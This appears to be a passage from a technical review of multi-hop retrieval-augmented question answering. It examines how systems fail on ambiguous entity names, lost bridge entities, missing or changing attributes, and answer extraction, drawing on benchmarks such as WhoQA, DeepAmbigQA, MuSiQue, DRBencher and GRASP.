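An entity's popularity matters much less once a system has the right page. When Chen and colleagues gave a reading model the gold page for questions about things other than people, its token F1 was 85.1 for popular entities and 81.8 for less popular ones. With 20 pages from DPR instead, the scores were 31.3 and 20.4. Some of the drop from the gold-page scores comes from missing pages, but a search for an ambiguous name can also return pages about several namesakes, which the model has to keep apart.

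Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Who*, isolated this problem by giving models the pages directly, with no search step. Their benchmark, WhoQA, has 5,152 questions, each about a property that several entities with the same name have. One example is the occupation of George Washington, since Wikipedia also has articles on an inventor and a jazz trombonist of that name. A response counts as correct only if it includes the answer for every namesake whose page the model received. GPT-3.5 was right 97.9% of the time when given one page at a time and 36.0% when given all the pages together. A prompt that warned of the conflict and gave examples raised the second figure to 58.9%. For Llama 3 70B, the three figures were 97.8%, 83.8% and 86.1%.

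The models also failed in different ways. Pham and colleagues reviewed responses that contained none of the right answers. GPT-3.5 gave no answer in 99% of its cases, often explaining that several people had the same name. Qwen1.5 72B gave no answer in only 8% of its cases, and it often picked one of the people without mentioning the others. A later step in a pipeline can at least act on an explanation.

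A model can also mix the namesakes together. For *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) took 36,000 questions from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the entities that share a name. One question is about the state where "Judge Day" was born, and it fits three judges, born in Alabama, Ohio and Rhode Island. A complete response gives each judge's full name with his state. A partial one does this for only some of them, an ambiguous one gives a single state without specifying the judge, and a merged one gives several states as if they belonged to one man. With worked examples in their prompts, GPT-4 gave a complete response to 58% of the questions and Mistral-7B, a small open model, to 43%. Without the examples, they scored 20 and 10 points lower, respectively. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes the merged error in longer texts. Given one of 500 ambiguous names, each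 shared by 4.6 entities on average, models can write a biography that combines true facts about different people as if they were one person.

#### DeepAmbigQA

Those experiments used models from 2023 and 2024 and gave them the pages. *DEEPAMBIGQA* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) added search and further hops. Its software chains operations on Wikidata into a plan, such as finding the cast of *City of God* and then the films those people directed. If several films have that title, the software runs the plan once for each, and the reference answer includes every result. Half of the 3,600 questions contain an ambiguous name, which has 3.3 possible meanings on average.

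GPT-5, the strongest model tested, found on average 71% of the correct items for questions without an ambiguous name and 48% for questions with one. Its precision, the share of its items that were correct, was above 90% on both. It produced exactly the right set for 21% of the unambiguous questions and 13% of the ambiguous ones. These exact-match figures look worse than they are, because a reference set has about nine or ten items and missing one makes the whole answer count as inexact. Human checkers also found errors in roughly 9% of the sampled questions.

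The two halves are not matched pairs, so ambiguity may not explain the whole difference. But the ambiguous questions have fewer steps on average (3.7 against 4.3) and involve about half as many entities, which should make them easier. GPT-5 failed mostly because it had not fetched the pages it needed. Some correct items were missing from the retrieved text in 71% of its failures, while it left out an item it had retrieved in only 12%.

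The ideal response to a DeepAmbigQA question covers every reading, but a MuSiQue question has one reference answer, so a system that answers for both albums called *Green* would fail exact match. Covering every reading also takes more searching. *MARCH* (2025), another benchmark of ambiguous multi-hop questions, notes that each reading can lead to a different bridge entity, and so to a separate set of documents. With two readings of "Green", the system has to look up two performers, one of them a band with several members.

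### What changes after the first hop

The ambiguous name comes from the user in the first hop and from an earlier step of the system in later hops. By then, a name such as "Steve Hillage" is only a string of text, and the page that showed which person it means may no longer be attached. The system can drop the name, replace it with a wrong one, or pass on a correct name that several entities share.

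Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost-in-Retrieval Problems in Retrieval Augmented Multi-Hop Question Answering*, found that language models often write a second sub-question with a phrase like "this author" where the name should be. One MuSiQue question is about the region that contains John Phan's birthplace, in the country of S-Fone, a Vietnamese mobile operator. The system correctly found that Phan was born in Da Nang, but its next sub-question was "In which region of S-Fone is this place located?", which mentions S-Fone but not Da Nang. The search returned a passage about S-Fone, which was founded in Ho Chi Minh City, and the system gave that city as its answer. The reference answer is the South Central Coast.

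Zhu and colleagues sampled 300 questions from each of MuSiQue, 2WikiMultihopQA and HotpotQA and measured Recall@2, the share of the needed passages that appear in the top two results, for the first two sub-questions of each. Recall@2 was 18.29% lower on average for the second sub-question. They then had a model use the earlier sub-questions and answers to rewrite any sub-question that contained a pronoun or similar word. Before rewriting, Recall@2 on MuSiQue was 55.5% for the first sub-question and 40.9% for the second. Rewriting raised the second to 58.8%.

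Removing the rewriting step also made the answers worse. Token F1 for one version of the full system fell from 50.5 to 38.2 on MuSiQue, but only from 62.6 to 59.7 on 2WikiMultihopQA. Many 2WikiMultihopQA questions are comparisons, which split into two independent lookups and so don't require finding a bridge entity.

Lee and Lim (2026) report in *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation* that rewriting, which repairs the problem after it occurs, recovers the missing entity in 79.3% of cases. Their method avoids the problem by having the model write each sub-question only after it has the previous answer. On 200 MuSiQue questions, token F1 was 39.4 when the model wrote all the sub-questions in advance, 45.4 with rewriting and 49.9 with their method. On HotpotQA, their method came last of the three, by about two points.

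Lee and Lim also describe a second way a system can lose track of an entity. Many systems split pages into single sentences, because short pieces are easier to search precisely. For a question about Daniel Day-Lewis's Oscar for *My Left Foot*, such a system may retrieve two sentences that both begin "He won the Academy Award for Best Actor", one from a passage about Day-Lewis and one from a passage about Tom Hanks. The system has retrieved the right sentence, but nothing in it identifies "he". To fix this, they put the name of the passage's main subject in front of each sentence.

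How much the names help depends on the test. When Lee and Lim supplied the same passages in every condition, splitting them into sentences lowered token F1 by 2.2 to 2.9 points, and adding the names raised it by 1.6 to 3.2. Exact match on MuSiQue did not improve. With real retrieval, the gain in token F1 ranged from 3.0 points on MuSiQue to 9.5 on 2WikiMultihopQA. One name per passage also can't help when a sentence in an article about Day-Lewis refers to somebody else.

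None of these methods corrects a wrong bridge entity. If the first hop wrongly returns R.E.M., a rewriting step puts R.E.M. into the second sub-question. The rewritten search will probably return good passages about R.E.M., and the run will appear more successful than one with a vague pronoun in the second sub-question.

### Linking, identifiers and clarifying questions

Linking each name to an entity before searching can catch the error earlier. Hou, Zhang and Meng (2025), in *Harnessing Deep LLM Participation for Robust Entity Linking*, use a language model throughout this process. The model first describes what a name likely refers to. BLINK then searches for candidates twice, once with the original text and once with this description, and the program merges the results into a list of at most ten. The model picks a number from the list, or 0 if no candidate fits. Finally, the model is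 given the whole sentence with every chosen entity filled in and reconsiders any that seem out of place.

Across ten text collections, this method had an average F1 of 0.825, against 0.799 for an earlier method that used a language model only to choose among candidates, and 0.770 for BLINK alone. The largest gain was on KORE, a set of short, deliberately ambiguous sentences, where it scored 0.873 and BLINK 0.618. KORE's texts average 76 characters, about the length of a question, so this is the most relevant of the ten results. On longer news texts, older specialised linkers sometimes did better. Linkers can also be sensitive to wording. Bootleg found the right page for 59.8% of the AmbER questions about things other than people, but only 3.5% when Chen and colleagues turned the same facts into statements to check.

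A linker returns an identifier, which a pipeline could pass from hop to hop with the name so that a later lookup could not return a different entity with the same name. However, the model needs a reliable source for the identifier. When Ji and colleagues gave models a tool for querying Wikidata directly, the results became much worse. On ambiguous questions, GPT-5's precision fell from 0.91 to 0.14 and its recall from 0.48 to 0.12, because the models wrote invalid queries or used the wrong identifiers. Prompting GPT-5 to work out the possible meanings of a name before searching worked better, raising its recall on these questions by 0.13, though exact match barely changed.

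A system can also ask the user, but it should do so only when the question is ambiguous. Several possible answers are not enough to show ambiguity, because the answers may be compatible. Lee, Park and colleagues contrast the capital of Georgia, which is Tbilisi or Atlanta, with the location of the Colosseum, which is Rome, Italy and Europe all at once. Their detector generates ten candidate answers, has a second model judge whether the answers in each pair contradict each other, and classifies the question from the pattern of contradictions. It improved F1 by up to 10.4% on ambiguous questions and up to 21.6% on unambiguous ones, compared with earlier detectors.

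Some ambiguity shows up only after a search. A user who asks whether "the language that descended from Common Brittonic" is still spoken probably thinks there is only one, until the results mention Welsh, Breton and Cornish. *A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) trains small models to check for ambiguity both before and after retrieval. Its 3,892 examples include 821 questions that look ambiguous but are clear from the earlier conversation. The best small model correctly decided whether to ask for clarification 96.6% of the time, while never asking would have been right for about 73% of the test questions. Larger models without this training asked too often or too rarely.

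Benchmarks like MuSiQue cannot measure whether asking a clarifying question helps, because there is no user to reply. A system that responded to the Green question with "Which album do you mean?" would score zero.

### Right tool, wrong target

Choosing the wrong entity is more serious when an agent acts on its choice. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Babu and Indukuri (2026) studied agents that send emails, edit documents and update customer records. They define an entity binding failure as a run in which the agent selects the correct tool but applies it to the wrong entity. For example, an agent told to "email Alex about the launch" may correctly choose the email tool but write to the wrong Alex. An evaluation that checks only the choice of tool would count this as a success.

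Researchers tested six methods on 60 tasks with five language models. No method ever chose the wrong tool, but those that acted immediately chose the wrong target in 24.0% to 26.0% of runs. Other methods blocked each tool call until the program had matched every entity on the tool's required list, such as an email's recipient, to a specific record. If several records remained plausible, the agent asked the user or held off. This eliminated wrong-target actions, but the agent completed fewer tasks directly.

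The rate of about one in four does not apply to everyday use. Babu and Indukuri designed the 60 tasks so that the right tool is always available and the target is ambiguous or easy to confuse with another. In some tasks, the instruction does not identify a single target, and any action counts as unsafe.

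## Retrieving the right attribute

At each hop, the system must find both the right entity and a particular fact about it. In an example from Mo and colleagues, the sub-question is where Trey Parker was born, and the search returns a passage about the animated series *South Park*. The passage includes the right entity, naming Parker as one of the creators, but doesn't give his birthplace.

### What a recall score hides

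Researchers usually score a search by its recall, the share of gold passages returned. Recall detects a failure to retrieve a gold passage, but it counts a hop as a success whenever the search returns that passage, even if the returned text lacks the needed fact and the model can only guess or rely on memory.

Recall can also look good when a chain is incomplete. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) tested a search system on 2,255 questions about news articles, each with two to four gold facts. The top ten results included at least one gold fact for 82% of the questions, but every gold fact for only 19%. Unless other retrieved articles stated the missing facts, the retrieved text could not fully support an answer to the remaining 81%.

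A simpler test checks whether the words of the answer appear anywhere in the retrieved text. Zhang and colleagues scored their retrievers this way in their study of rare entities. A passage can pass this test by mentioning the right city for an unrelated reason. Mo and colleagues found the words of the intermediate answer in the retrieved text at 59.8% of MuSiQue hops, while their LLM judge rated the text sufficient at only 49.1%. String matching can also reject correct answers. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 50 failures and found that 4% were equivalent answers, such as "novel" where the reference was "fiction".

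### Three outcomes in MuSiQue

Mo and colleagues measured the three outcomes separately. Their Self-Ask pipeline used the keyword method BM25 to search 507,494 passages taken from MuSiQue's training and development questions. For every hop, they gave the judge the sub-question and all the passages gathered so far. They withheld the intermediate answer so that the judge couldn't simply look for it, and told the judge to accept facts that a passage implies or paraphrases. The pipeline and the judge both ran on GPT-4.1-mini.

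The judge rated the text sufficient for 68.5% of first hops, 43.7% of second hops, 30.7% of third hops and 18.5% of fourth hops. Only 405 questions have a fourth hop, and these are the hardest, but the rate also falls steeply between the first and second hops, which every question has. A later sub-question usually depends on an entity that the system must first find, so the system can't search for the evidence in advance.

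Mo and colleagues then checked which hops had their gold passage. Of the 6,401 hops with complete records, 30.7% failed at retrieval, 27.3% lacked the fact, and 42.0% had both the passage and the fact. They conclude that absent facts cause 47% of hop-level failures, and that even a perfect retriever would not fix these failures.

#### Searching again

If retrieval failures and absent facts are different problems, a second search should help only with retrieval failures. Mo and colleagues tried two methods. One rephrases the sub-question and adds three more passages. The other, reranking, collects 20 candidates and uses a slower, more accurate model to choose the best three. Where the gold passage had been missing, rephrasing raised accuracy by 8.6 points and reranking by 25.3. Where the gold passage had been retrieved but lacked the fact, accuracy fell by 0.5 points.

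A working system has no record of which hops have failed, so the team trained a small classifier to predict the judge's rating from the sub-question and the passages. It matched the judge's rating on 79.4% of hops. A rule based only on retrieval recall matched 68.1%, and always giving the more common rating would have matched 50.9%. The classifier's flags also predicted wrong final answers. The pipeline answered 68.7% of questions correctly when the classifier flagged no hop and 8.5% when it flagged four.

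| Method on MuSiQue | No second search | Second search at flagged hops | Second search at every hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 51.9% | 55.6% | 54.6% |
| Reranking | 51.8% | 60.3% | 60.9% |

Rephrasing only at flagged hops took half as many extra searches as rephrasing at every hop, for about the same gain. On three-hop questions, rephrasing at every hop lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, probably because the extra passages distracted the model, while rephrasing at flagged hops raised it by 2.1. On HotpotQA, another benchmark, rephrasing at every hop gained 9.0 points and rephrasing at flagged hops gained 5.1. Neither method made a meaningful difference on 2WikiMultihopQA, where the pipeline already answered 78.8% of questions correctly.

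Mo and colleagues also trained the reasoning model on 654 of its own successful runs. This raised its accuracy from 48.1% to 51.6% without any additional searching.

#### 27% or 9%?

The 27.3% figure for absent facts depends on when a gold passage counts as fetched. It includes gold passages from anywhere in the accumulated text. Mo and colleagues also report a stricter count, which requires the gold passage to be retrieved at the hop that needs it. The two counts give very different pictures:

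| | Accumulated passages | Passage fetched at that hop |
|---|---|---|
| Gold passage fetched, text sufficient | 2,690 | 2,677 |
| Gold passage fetched, fact absent | 1,749 | 598 |
| Gold passage not fetched | 1,962 | 3,129 |

On the stricter count, absent facts make up about 9% of hops. The looser count adds 1,164 hops at which the system had the gold passage, but the judge found the fact at only 13 of them, or about 1%, compared with 82% when the passage arrived at its own hop. Arriving at a different time seems unlikely to make the same kind of passage so much less informative. The gap may arise because the looser count includes some gold passages that the system fetched only after the judge had rated the hop.

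The stricter figure therefore seems safer. It also matches Mo and colleagues' statement that absent facts stay at around 9% at every depth, so the decline from the first hop to the fourth comes from retrieval failures.

The 47% share is also flawed because it counts every missed gold passage as a failure. In about 455 of the 1,962 retrieval failures, the judge found the text sufficient because another passage stated the fact. On the stricter count, 3,259 hops lacked sufficient text, and absent facts account for 598 of them, or 18%. A retriever still can't fix these 598, and a recall score would count them all as successes.

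### Why would a gold passage lack its fact?

A fact may be absent because the text doesn't contain it, the sub-question was badly posed or the judge made a mistake. The evidence suggests all three contribute.

Mo and colleagues reran the pipeline with Contriever, a retriever that compares embeddings. On the stricter count, the number of absent facts rose from 598 with BM25 to 725 with Contriever. When both retrievers fetched the gold passage for a hop, 77% of the facts absent with BM25 were also absent with Contriever. For each absent fact, the team also searched every passage in the pool that contained the answer's words. In 97.7% of the MuSiQue cases, none stated the fact.

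MuSiQue's question selection helps to explain this. Trivedi and colleagues removed single-hop questions whose answer did not appear in the paragraph, so a gold passage always contains the answer's words, but it need not state how the answer relates to the subject. Two of their five source collections, T-REx and Zero Shot RE, pair facts from a database with Wikipedia text, and a sentence can name both a person and a city without saying that the person was born there. According to *ConRAG*, 2WikiMultihopQA similarly requires the first paragraph of a compositional or inference question to mention the bridge entity and the second to mention the answer.

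Results on the other two benchmarks are consistent with this. HotpotQA's workers wrote their questions while reading the paragraphs, and absent facts affected only 3.1% of hops in a sample of 1,000 bridge questions. In 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions come from Wikidata, the rate was 16.6% for multi-step questions but 2.7% for comparisons. Comparisons often rely on facts such as dates of birth, which Wikipedia articles usually give in their first sentence.

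These gaps are in a pool of paragraphs much smaller than Wikipedia as a whole. A missing fact may be in a later section of the same article, in its summary box or in Wikidata. An agent with access to those sources could find it, so the limit Mo and colleagues place on better retrieval may not hold outside their corpus.

Of the 6,404 sub-questions, 2,304 were in MuSiQue's shorthand before Mo and colleagues had them rewritten. For example, "Ciudad Deportiva ≫ owner" became "Who owns Ciudad Deportiva?" The name is Spanish for "sports city", and several football clubs have a training ground called that. A passage about one of them may not settle the question as written, and a careful judge could call it insufficient. A property can also be narrower than the text, as "spouse" is in the Green question.

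A poor sub-question can also cause a retrieval failure by misdirecting the search. Zhu and colleagues found this when later sub-questions left out the name of their entity. *Doctor-RAG* (2026), a method for repairing failed runs, therefore uses a model to decide, when the evidence is insufficient, whether the retriever missed the text or received a bad query. Mo and colleagues do not make this distinction.

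Mo and colleagues sampled 200 hops, 100 from each class of rating, and the judge was stricter than the human annotators on 12 of them. If the classes were the judge's own ratings, about 12% of its "insufficient" ratings were too strict, or roughly 390 across the whole set. These mistakes seem most likely where the gold passage was present but only hinted at the fact, so a person might have found many of the 598 facts counted as absent.

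A second study, which used no retriever, also suggests that judges are strict. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether the 20 paragraphs that MuSiQue supplies with each question were sufficient to answer it. The paragraphs include every gold passage, but the model rated the text insufficient for 55.4% of the 500 questions tested. Cutting the text off at 6,000 tokens does not explain this, since raising the limit to 10,000 made almost no difference.

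The two studies roughly agree. In Mo and colleagues' stricter count, 18.3% of the gold passages retrieved at their own hop lacked the fact needed for that hop. If facts were missing independently at that rate, about 41% of MuSiQue questions would be missing at least one.

Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it allows a definite, plausible answer to the question, whether or not that answer is correct. If the text fits several answers, it must also contain a way to decide between them. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because he could live in Paris, Texas. Adding a sentence about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille would make it sufficient. By this standard, a question about "the spouse of a cast member" of a film is unanswerable when the text lists many cast members, and MuSiQue has many questions like this. The judge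 agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test examples, but none of these came from MuSiQue.

Human performance is the best reason to doubt that more than half of MuSiQue's questions lack support. Workers tested by Trivedi and colleagues scored 78.0 in token F1 on questions with paragraphs of this kind. Some may have picked the only answer of the right type without following the chain, but a score that high would be very unlikely if most questions couldn't be answered from the paragraphs. People probably accept a passage that implies a relation, while a judge looking for the stated fact often does not.

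### DRBencher: naming the entity and missing the number

MuSiQue's attributes are mostly names of people, places and works, which a model can often guess. *DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) presents a program of the same name that generates questions about numerical properties instead. The solver has to identify an unnamed entity, look up one or more of these properties and do a calculation.

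The program works backwards from the answer. It first picks an entity with numerical properties in Wikidata, such as a mountain or a city, and a formula that uses them, such as population density. It then runs the formula on the stored values to get the reference answer. For company accounts, software vulnerabilities and chemical compounds, the values come from specialised databases.

The program also collects chains of up to two steps that lead out from the entity in Wikidata. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, turns each chain into a clue, and the program keeps a clue only if both the chain and the corresponding Wikipedia article support it. Each question needs at least three supported clues from three different chains. The model then writes a question that describes the entity through these clues without naming it. In one question, about pendulum drift, the unnamed entity is the Zugspitze,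 Germany's highest mountain, and the solver needs its elevation of 2,962 metres. Another question asks for the population density of the Chilean city of Los Ángeles, also unnamed, so the solver must find both its population and its area.

Lee and colleagues measure the complexity of a question with a simple index:

$$\text{CCI} = E + P$$

*E* is the number of entities to identify, and *P* is the number of different properties to look up for each. The Zugspitze question has an index of 2 and the Los Ángeles question has an index of 3. Averaged over six models, accuracy was 18.8% on questions with an index of 2, 11.1% at 3 and 7.4% at 4 or more. The index doesn't account for how obscure a property is. Among questions with an index of 2, the models averaged 37.5% in history and 34.7% in biochemistry, but about 6% in finance and computer security.

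#### Results by stage

The program produced 354 questions, and the test used the 268 that human reviewers accepted. Each model tried every question three times. An answer had to be within 2% of the reference, or exact for questions about history. The last four columns of the table give the share of each model's failures that the researchers assigned to each cause.

| Model | Named the entity | Correct answer | Wrong property value | Wrong entity | Wrong calculation | Wrong value or formula, unclear which |
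|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.1% | 20.1% | 64.0% | 14.0% | 15.0% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.4% | 18.4% | 45.5% | 22.1% | 0.5% | 32.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.1% | 10.6% | 54.5% | 17.8% | 0.0% | 27.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.5% | 17.9% | 51.8% | 25.9% | 19.6% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 62.8% | 10.0% | 38.5% | 39.7% | 2.4% | 17.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 70.6% | 6.8% | 51.8% | 29.9% | 0.0% | 17.9% |

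Wrong property values caused the most failures for every model except Qwen3-30B, which named the wrong entity slightly more often. The true share of wrong values may be higher, because the researchers could not always tell from a model's reasoning whether it had used a wrong value or a wrong formula. Naming an entity and knowing its numbers are different abilities. The models named 86.8% of the entities in finance, their best field, but answered only 5.6% of the questions there correctly.

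The models in the test apparently couldn't search the web. The prompt in the appendix asks a model to think step by step and return the entity and a number, and the listed test settings include no browser, search engine or code tool. Lee and colleagues write that the models recalled approximate or incorrect values from parametric memory. Their name for the main cause of failure, "property retrieval", therefore refers to remembering a number. The test shows that a model can often recognise a mountain from clues and still misremember its height, but it doesn't measure how often an agent with a search tool would read the wrong height from a page.

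A filter also made the questions harder than a random sample would be. The generating model tried each question ten times from memory and ten times with a browser, specialist databases and a code interpreter. The program discarded any question the model answered correctly in at least half of either set of tries. The 20% is therefore accuracy on questions that another model usually got wrong, even with tools. The number of questions kept depends heavily on the model used for filtering. Repeating the process with Llama 4 Maverick left 193 questions, compared with 113 for gpt-oss-120b.

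The 2% tolerance adds another difficulty because population density depends on the year of the count. A city growing 1% a year will be outside the tolerance in about two years. A model that uses a newer census than Wikidata could be marked wrong despite having the better number, and the human reviewers did trace some of the generator's errors to outdated database entries.

### Attributes with several values

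A chain works best when each attribute has exactly one value, like a place of birth. But many attributes, such as children, occupations and employers, can have several, so a retrieved page can contain a true value that differs from the one in the benchmark.

The last step of one MuSiQue question asks when Napoleon occupied Vienna, and the reference answer is 1805. He occupied the city again in 1809, so a system that retrieves a passage about the second occupation has the right entity, the right property and a true value, but its answer fails exact match. The problem is worse in the middle of a chain, where later steps depend on the value. Another question goes through the continent of Aruba, which MuSiQue records as South America, to reach Brazil, a "colonial holding" on that continent once governed by Portugal. Many reference works place Aruba in North America, and a system that follows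 them has to look for a Portuguese colony there.

Builders of newer tests often remove attributes that can have more than one valid answer. *MAPLE* (2026), a method for testing what models know, has a language model label each candidate fact as having one valid answer, several, or an uncertain number, and keeps only the facts with one. Its instructions count a drug that treats several diseases, or a company headquarters that has moved, as having several answers. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) keeps relations such as "capital of" but drops "has child", because an answer that differs from the recorded child may still be correct. It notes that MQuAKE, an earlier multi-hop benchmark, does not enforce a single answer for every pair of subject and relation.

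Limiting questions to those with one answer makes scoring cleaner but the test less realistic, because many ordinary questions, such as those about children, jobs and awards, have several answers. *Theseus in the Graph* (2026) tests both kinds. In its single-answer setting, it keeps a chain of Wikidata facts only if the chain ends in one valid answer. One chain goes from the fashion house Miu Miu to its founder, Miuccia Prada, then to the University of Milan, where she studied, and then to Milan. In the multi-answer setting, it keeps every valid endpoint and accepts any of them. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) treats the number of answers as a measure of difficulty, using Wikidata questions with one, two, four or six correct answers.

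Accepting any valid value works at the end of a chain, but in the middle each value is a different bridge entity and can lead to a different final answer. For example, a question might ask where a politician's child went to school when the politician has three children. If the benchmark records only one child, one school and one gold passage, it will count a system that follows another child as having failed at the first hop, even though the system's search worked.

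### Attributes that change

Some attributes, such as a footballer's team or a country's prime minister, have one value at a time but change over the years. *SQuIREL* (2026) describes how Wikidata can store the same fact as either a plain triple or a fuller statement, which can also have references and qualifiers (extra details such as the dates between which the fact held). A benchmark built from plain triples lacks these dates. *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* (2026) argues that people need to understand the different kinds of qualifiers to write correct queries. For example, a program that queries Buddy Hield's team without checking the dates can receive a former team along with the current one.

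*HoH* (2025), a benchmark of outdated information, distinguishes questions that specify a time from questions about the present. For the first kind, the system has to find the value for the stated date, even if newer pages are easier to find. For the second, it has to recognise which of several retrieved pages is current. An outdated page can therefore be the gold passage for a question about an earlier date but lead to a wrong answer about the present.

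A model may also answer with an older value from memory instead of the retrieved one. *ViAdminShift* (2026) reports earlier findings that models often choose the current value in a multiple-choice test but give an outdated one when they answer freely. Its own benchmark covers the 2025 reform that redrew Vietnam's administrative map, and it stores the old answer for each changed fact so that a scorer can tell outdated values from other mistakes. It also includes places that the reform didn't affect. If a model does equally badly on those, the reform is probably not the cause of its errors.

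Another way to detect outdated knowledge is to check the dates a model gives. TDBench, introduced in *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025), generates questions from databases that record when each fact held. It checks the dates in a model's explanation as well as the final answer, because a model can name the right person and get the dates wrong. In a chain, a wrong date may not affect the answer at one hop but can cause a wrong answer at the next if that sub-question depends on the date.

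Knowing in advance which attributes are likely to have changed would help a pipeline. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) introduces RecencyQA, a set of questions labelled with the expected time until the answer changes and whether that time depends on context. A system could use these labels to decide whether to use a stored value or search again.

Reference answers also go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) checked the time-sensitive questions in several older benchmarks against the facts as of 19 July 2025 and found that between 24% and 64% of them, depending on the benchmark, had an outdated reference answer. In more than half of the comparisons, over 10% of the models' responses were currently correct but marked wrong. If the value needed for a hop has changed, a system that finds the current value can therefore appear to have failed to retrieve the right attribute.

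## Extracting the answer from the retrieved text

An extraction error occurs when the system retrieves text that states the needed fact but returns something else. Recall scores do not detect these errors, or cases where the fact is absent from the text.

### Wrong answers with all the evidence in view

*PRISM* (Nahid and Rafiei, 2025) describes a system that selects evidence for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. One model call splits the question into sub-questions, a second keeps only the passages that clearly help answer them, and a third searches the rejected passages for evidence that is still missing. The last two calls alternate for up to three rounds, and GPT-4o then answers from the passages they kept. Recall is high, at 83% of the gold passages on MuSiQue and 91% on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, because the system picks from the paragraphs that each benchmark supplies with its questions instead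 of searching Wikipedia.

The system gave many wrong answers even though it had kept every gold passage. This was true of 37% of the answers that did not match the reference on HotpotQA, 33% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 53% on MuSiQue. *DetouR* (2026), which presents a method for search agents, reports higher shares in a similar count over 6,000 runs per benchmark.

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
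|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM: wrong answers with all gold evidence kept | 37.1% | 32.7% | 53.6% |
| PRISM: exact match when given only the gold evidence | 64.8% | 61.4% | 38.8% |
| DetouR: wrong answers with all gold pages in view | 57% | 55% | not tested |
| DetouR: exact match when given only the gold pages | 57.3% | 48.8% | not tested |

The shares in the first and third rows depend on the retriever as much as on the reader. If a better search removes half of the retrieval failures, extraction errors make up a larger share of the remaining errors, even though the model reads no worse. The rows for gold evidence alone are a better measure of reading ability, and the scores there are low. On MuSiQue, GPT-4o's answer didn't match the reference on about 61% of questions when it was given only the gold passages.

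Not all of those are extraction errors. Both studies report exact match, so some answers counted as wrong are correct but worded differently. Nahid and Rafiei also gave their model no examples of the short answers that the benchmarks expect, which probably made such mismatches more common. Some MuSiQue gold passages don't state the fact they are meant to supply. These two problems inflate the MuSiQue figure in particular, by an amount that can't be determined from the percentages.

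Irrelevant text makes it harder to extract the answer. GPT-4o's exact match on MuSiQue was 19.8% with all 20 paragraphs, 31.2% with the system's selection and 38.8% with the gold passages alone. Nahid and Rafiei also read 100 MuSiQue answers from each of the first two conditions and found claims unsupported by the text in 48% of the answers from the full set and 37% of those from the selection.

### Fifty failed traces

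Percentages like these show where errors occur but not what went wrong. Jenkins, Vinayak and Hu (2026), in *GRASP*, read the complete logs of 50 MuSiQue questions that their system got wrong. In GRASP, a planner splits the question into dependent sub-questions, and a separate sub-agent searches for each answer. A sub-agent receives the original question, its own sub-question and the earlier sub-questions with their answers, but not the passages those answers came from. The model was Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning set to the minimum.

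Jenkins and colleagues attributed 23 of the 50 failures to judgement errors, in which a sub-agent had enough evidence but still reached the wrong conclusion. Bad plans caused 13 and retrieval errors caused 8. The remaining 6 were dataset errors, where MuSiQue had joined two entities with the same name. Of the other 44 failures, 36 occurred in planning or reading. Mo and colleagues found far more trouble in retrieval, but they counted every hop rather than only the failed questions, and their pipeline used keyword search. GRASP's sub-agents can also rewrite a query and search again.

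With only 50 traces, the true share of judgement errors among GRASP's failures could be anywhere from about a third to 60%, even if the sample is fair. The list of causes also has no category for correct answers worded differently from the reference. Some of the 23 judgement errors may be answers of this kind, since GRASP's token F1 on MuSiQue (65.1) is well above its exact match (50.5).

#### Four kinds of judgement error

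Four causes recur among the 23, though Jenkins and colleagues do not give a count for each. They describe each cause in only a phrase, so cases from other sources help to explain them.

A sub-agent may choose the most prominent of several candidates that the evidence supports. For example, if a search for the performer of *Green* returns passages about two albums with that title, the sub-agent might answer "R.E.M.", the more famous performer, when the full question requires the other one.

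The model may also answer at the wrong level of detail. One MuSiQue question asks which county contains the birthplace of Lloyd Dane, a racing driver from Eldon, Missouri. The gold passage places Eldon in Miller County, Missouri. Dane was born in Missouri, but "Missouri" is a wrong answer because the question asks for a county. Such errors are hard to catch automatically, since the answer concerns the right entity and comes from the right sentence. *StepGap* (2026) describes a program that checks whether the evidence supports each step of a chain. Of 13 faulty steps that the program let through, 6 had this kind of error, such as a year instead of a full birth date or a district instead of a municipality.

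A third cause is that the model answers from memory instead of from the text, for example by naming one of Buddy Hield's later teams rather than the one in the frozen HotpotQA paragraph. StepGap's errors include a similar kind, in which the text contains part of what the step needs and the model fills in the rest incorrectly from memory. In that case no passage contradicts the answer, so the log shows no conflict.

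The last cause is that the sub-agent misreads the sub-question and extracts a related fact instead of the answer. In an example from *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (Diehl and Lim, 2026), the question asks for the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham. The retrieved passages identify Eleanor de Bohun as his mother and Mary de Bohun as Eleanor's sister, which makes Mary the aunt. An agent given five attempts, with written feedback after each failure, named his mother every time.

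*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026), a study of multi-hop questions about science, adds to these four two more ways a model can fail despite having good evidence. The model can paraphrase so vaguely that it never names the required entity, or it can merge several entities into one claim, as models did with the three judges called Day.

#### Where in the chain

Of the 23 judgement errors, 4 came at the first sub-question, 10 at the second, 8 at the third and 1 at the fourth. The concentration in the middle matters because GRASP cannot go back and revise a sub-agent's answer, and every later sub-agent builds on it.

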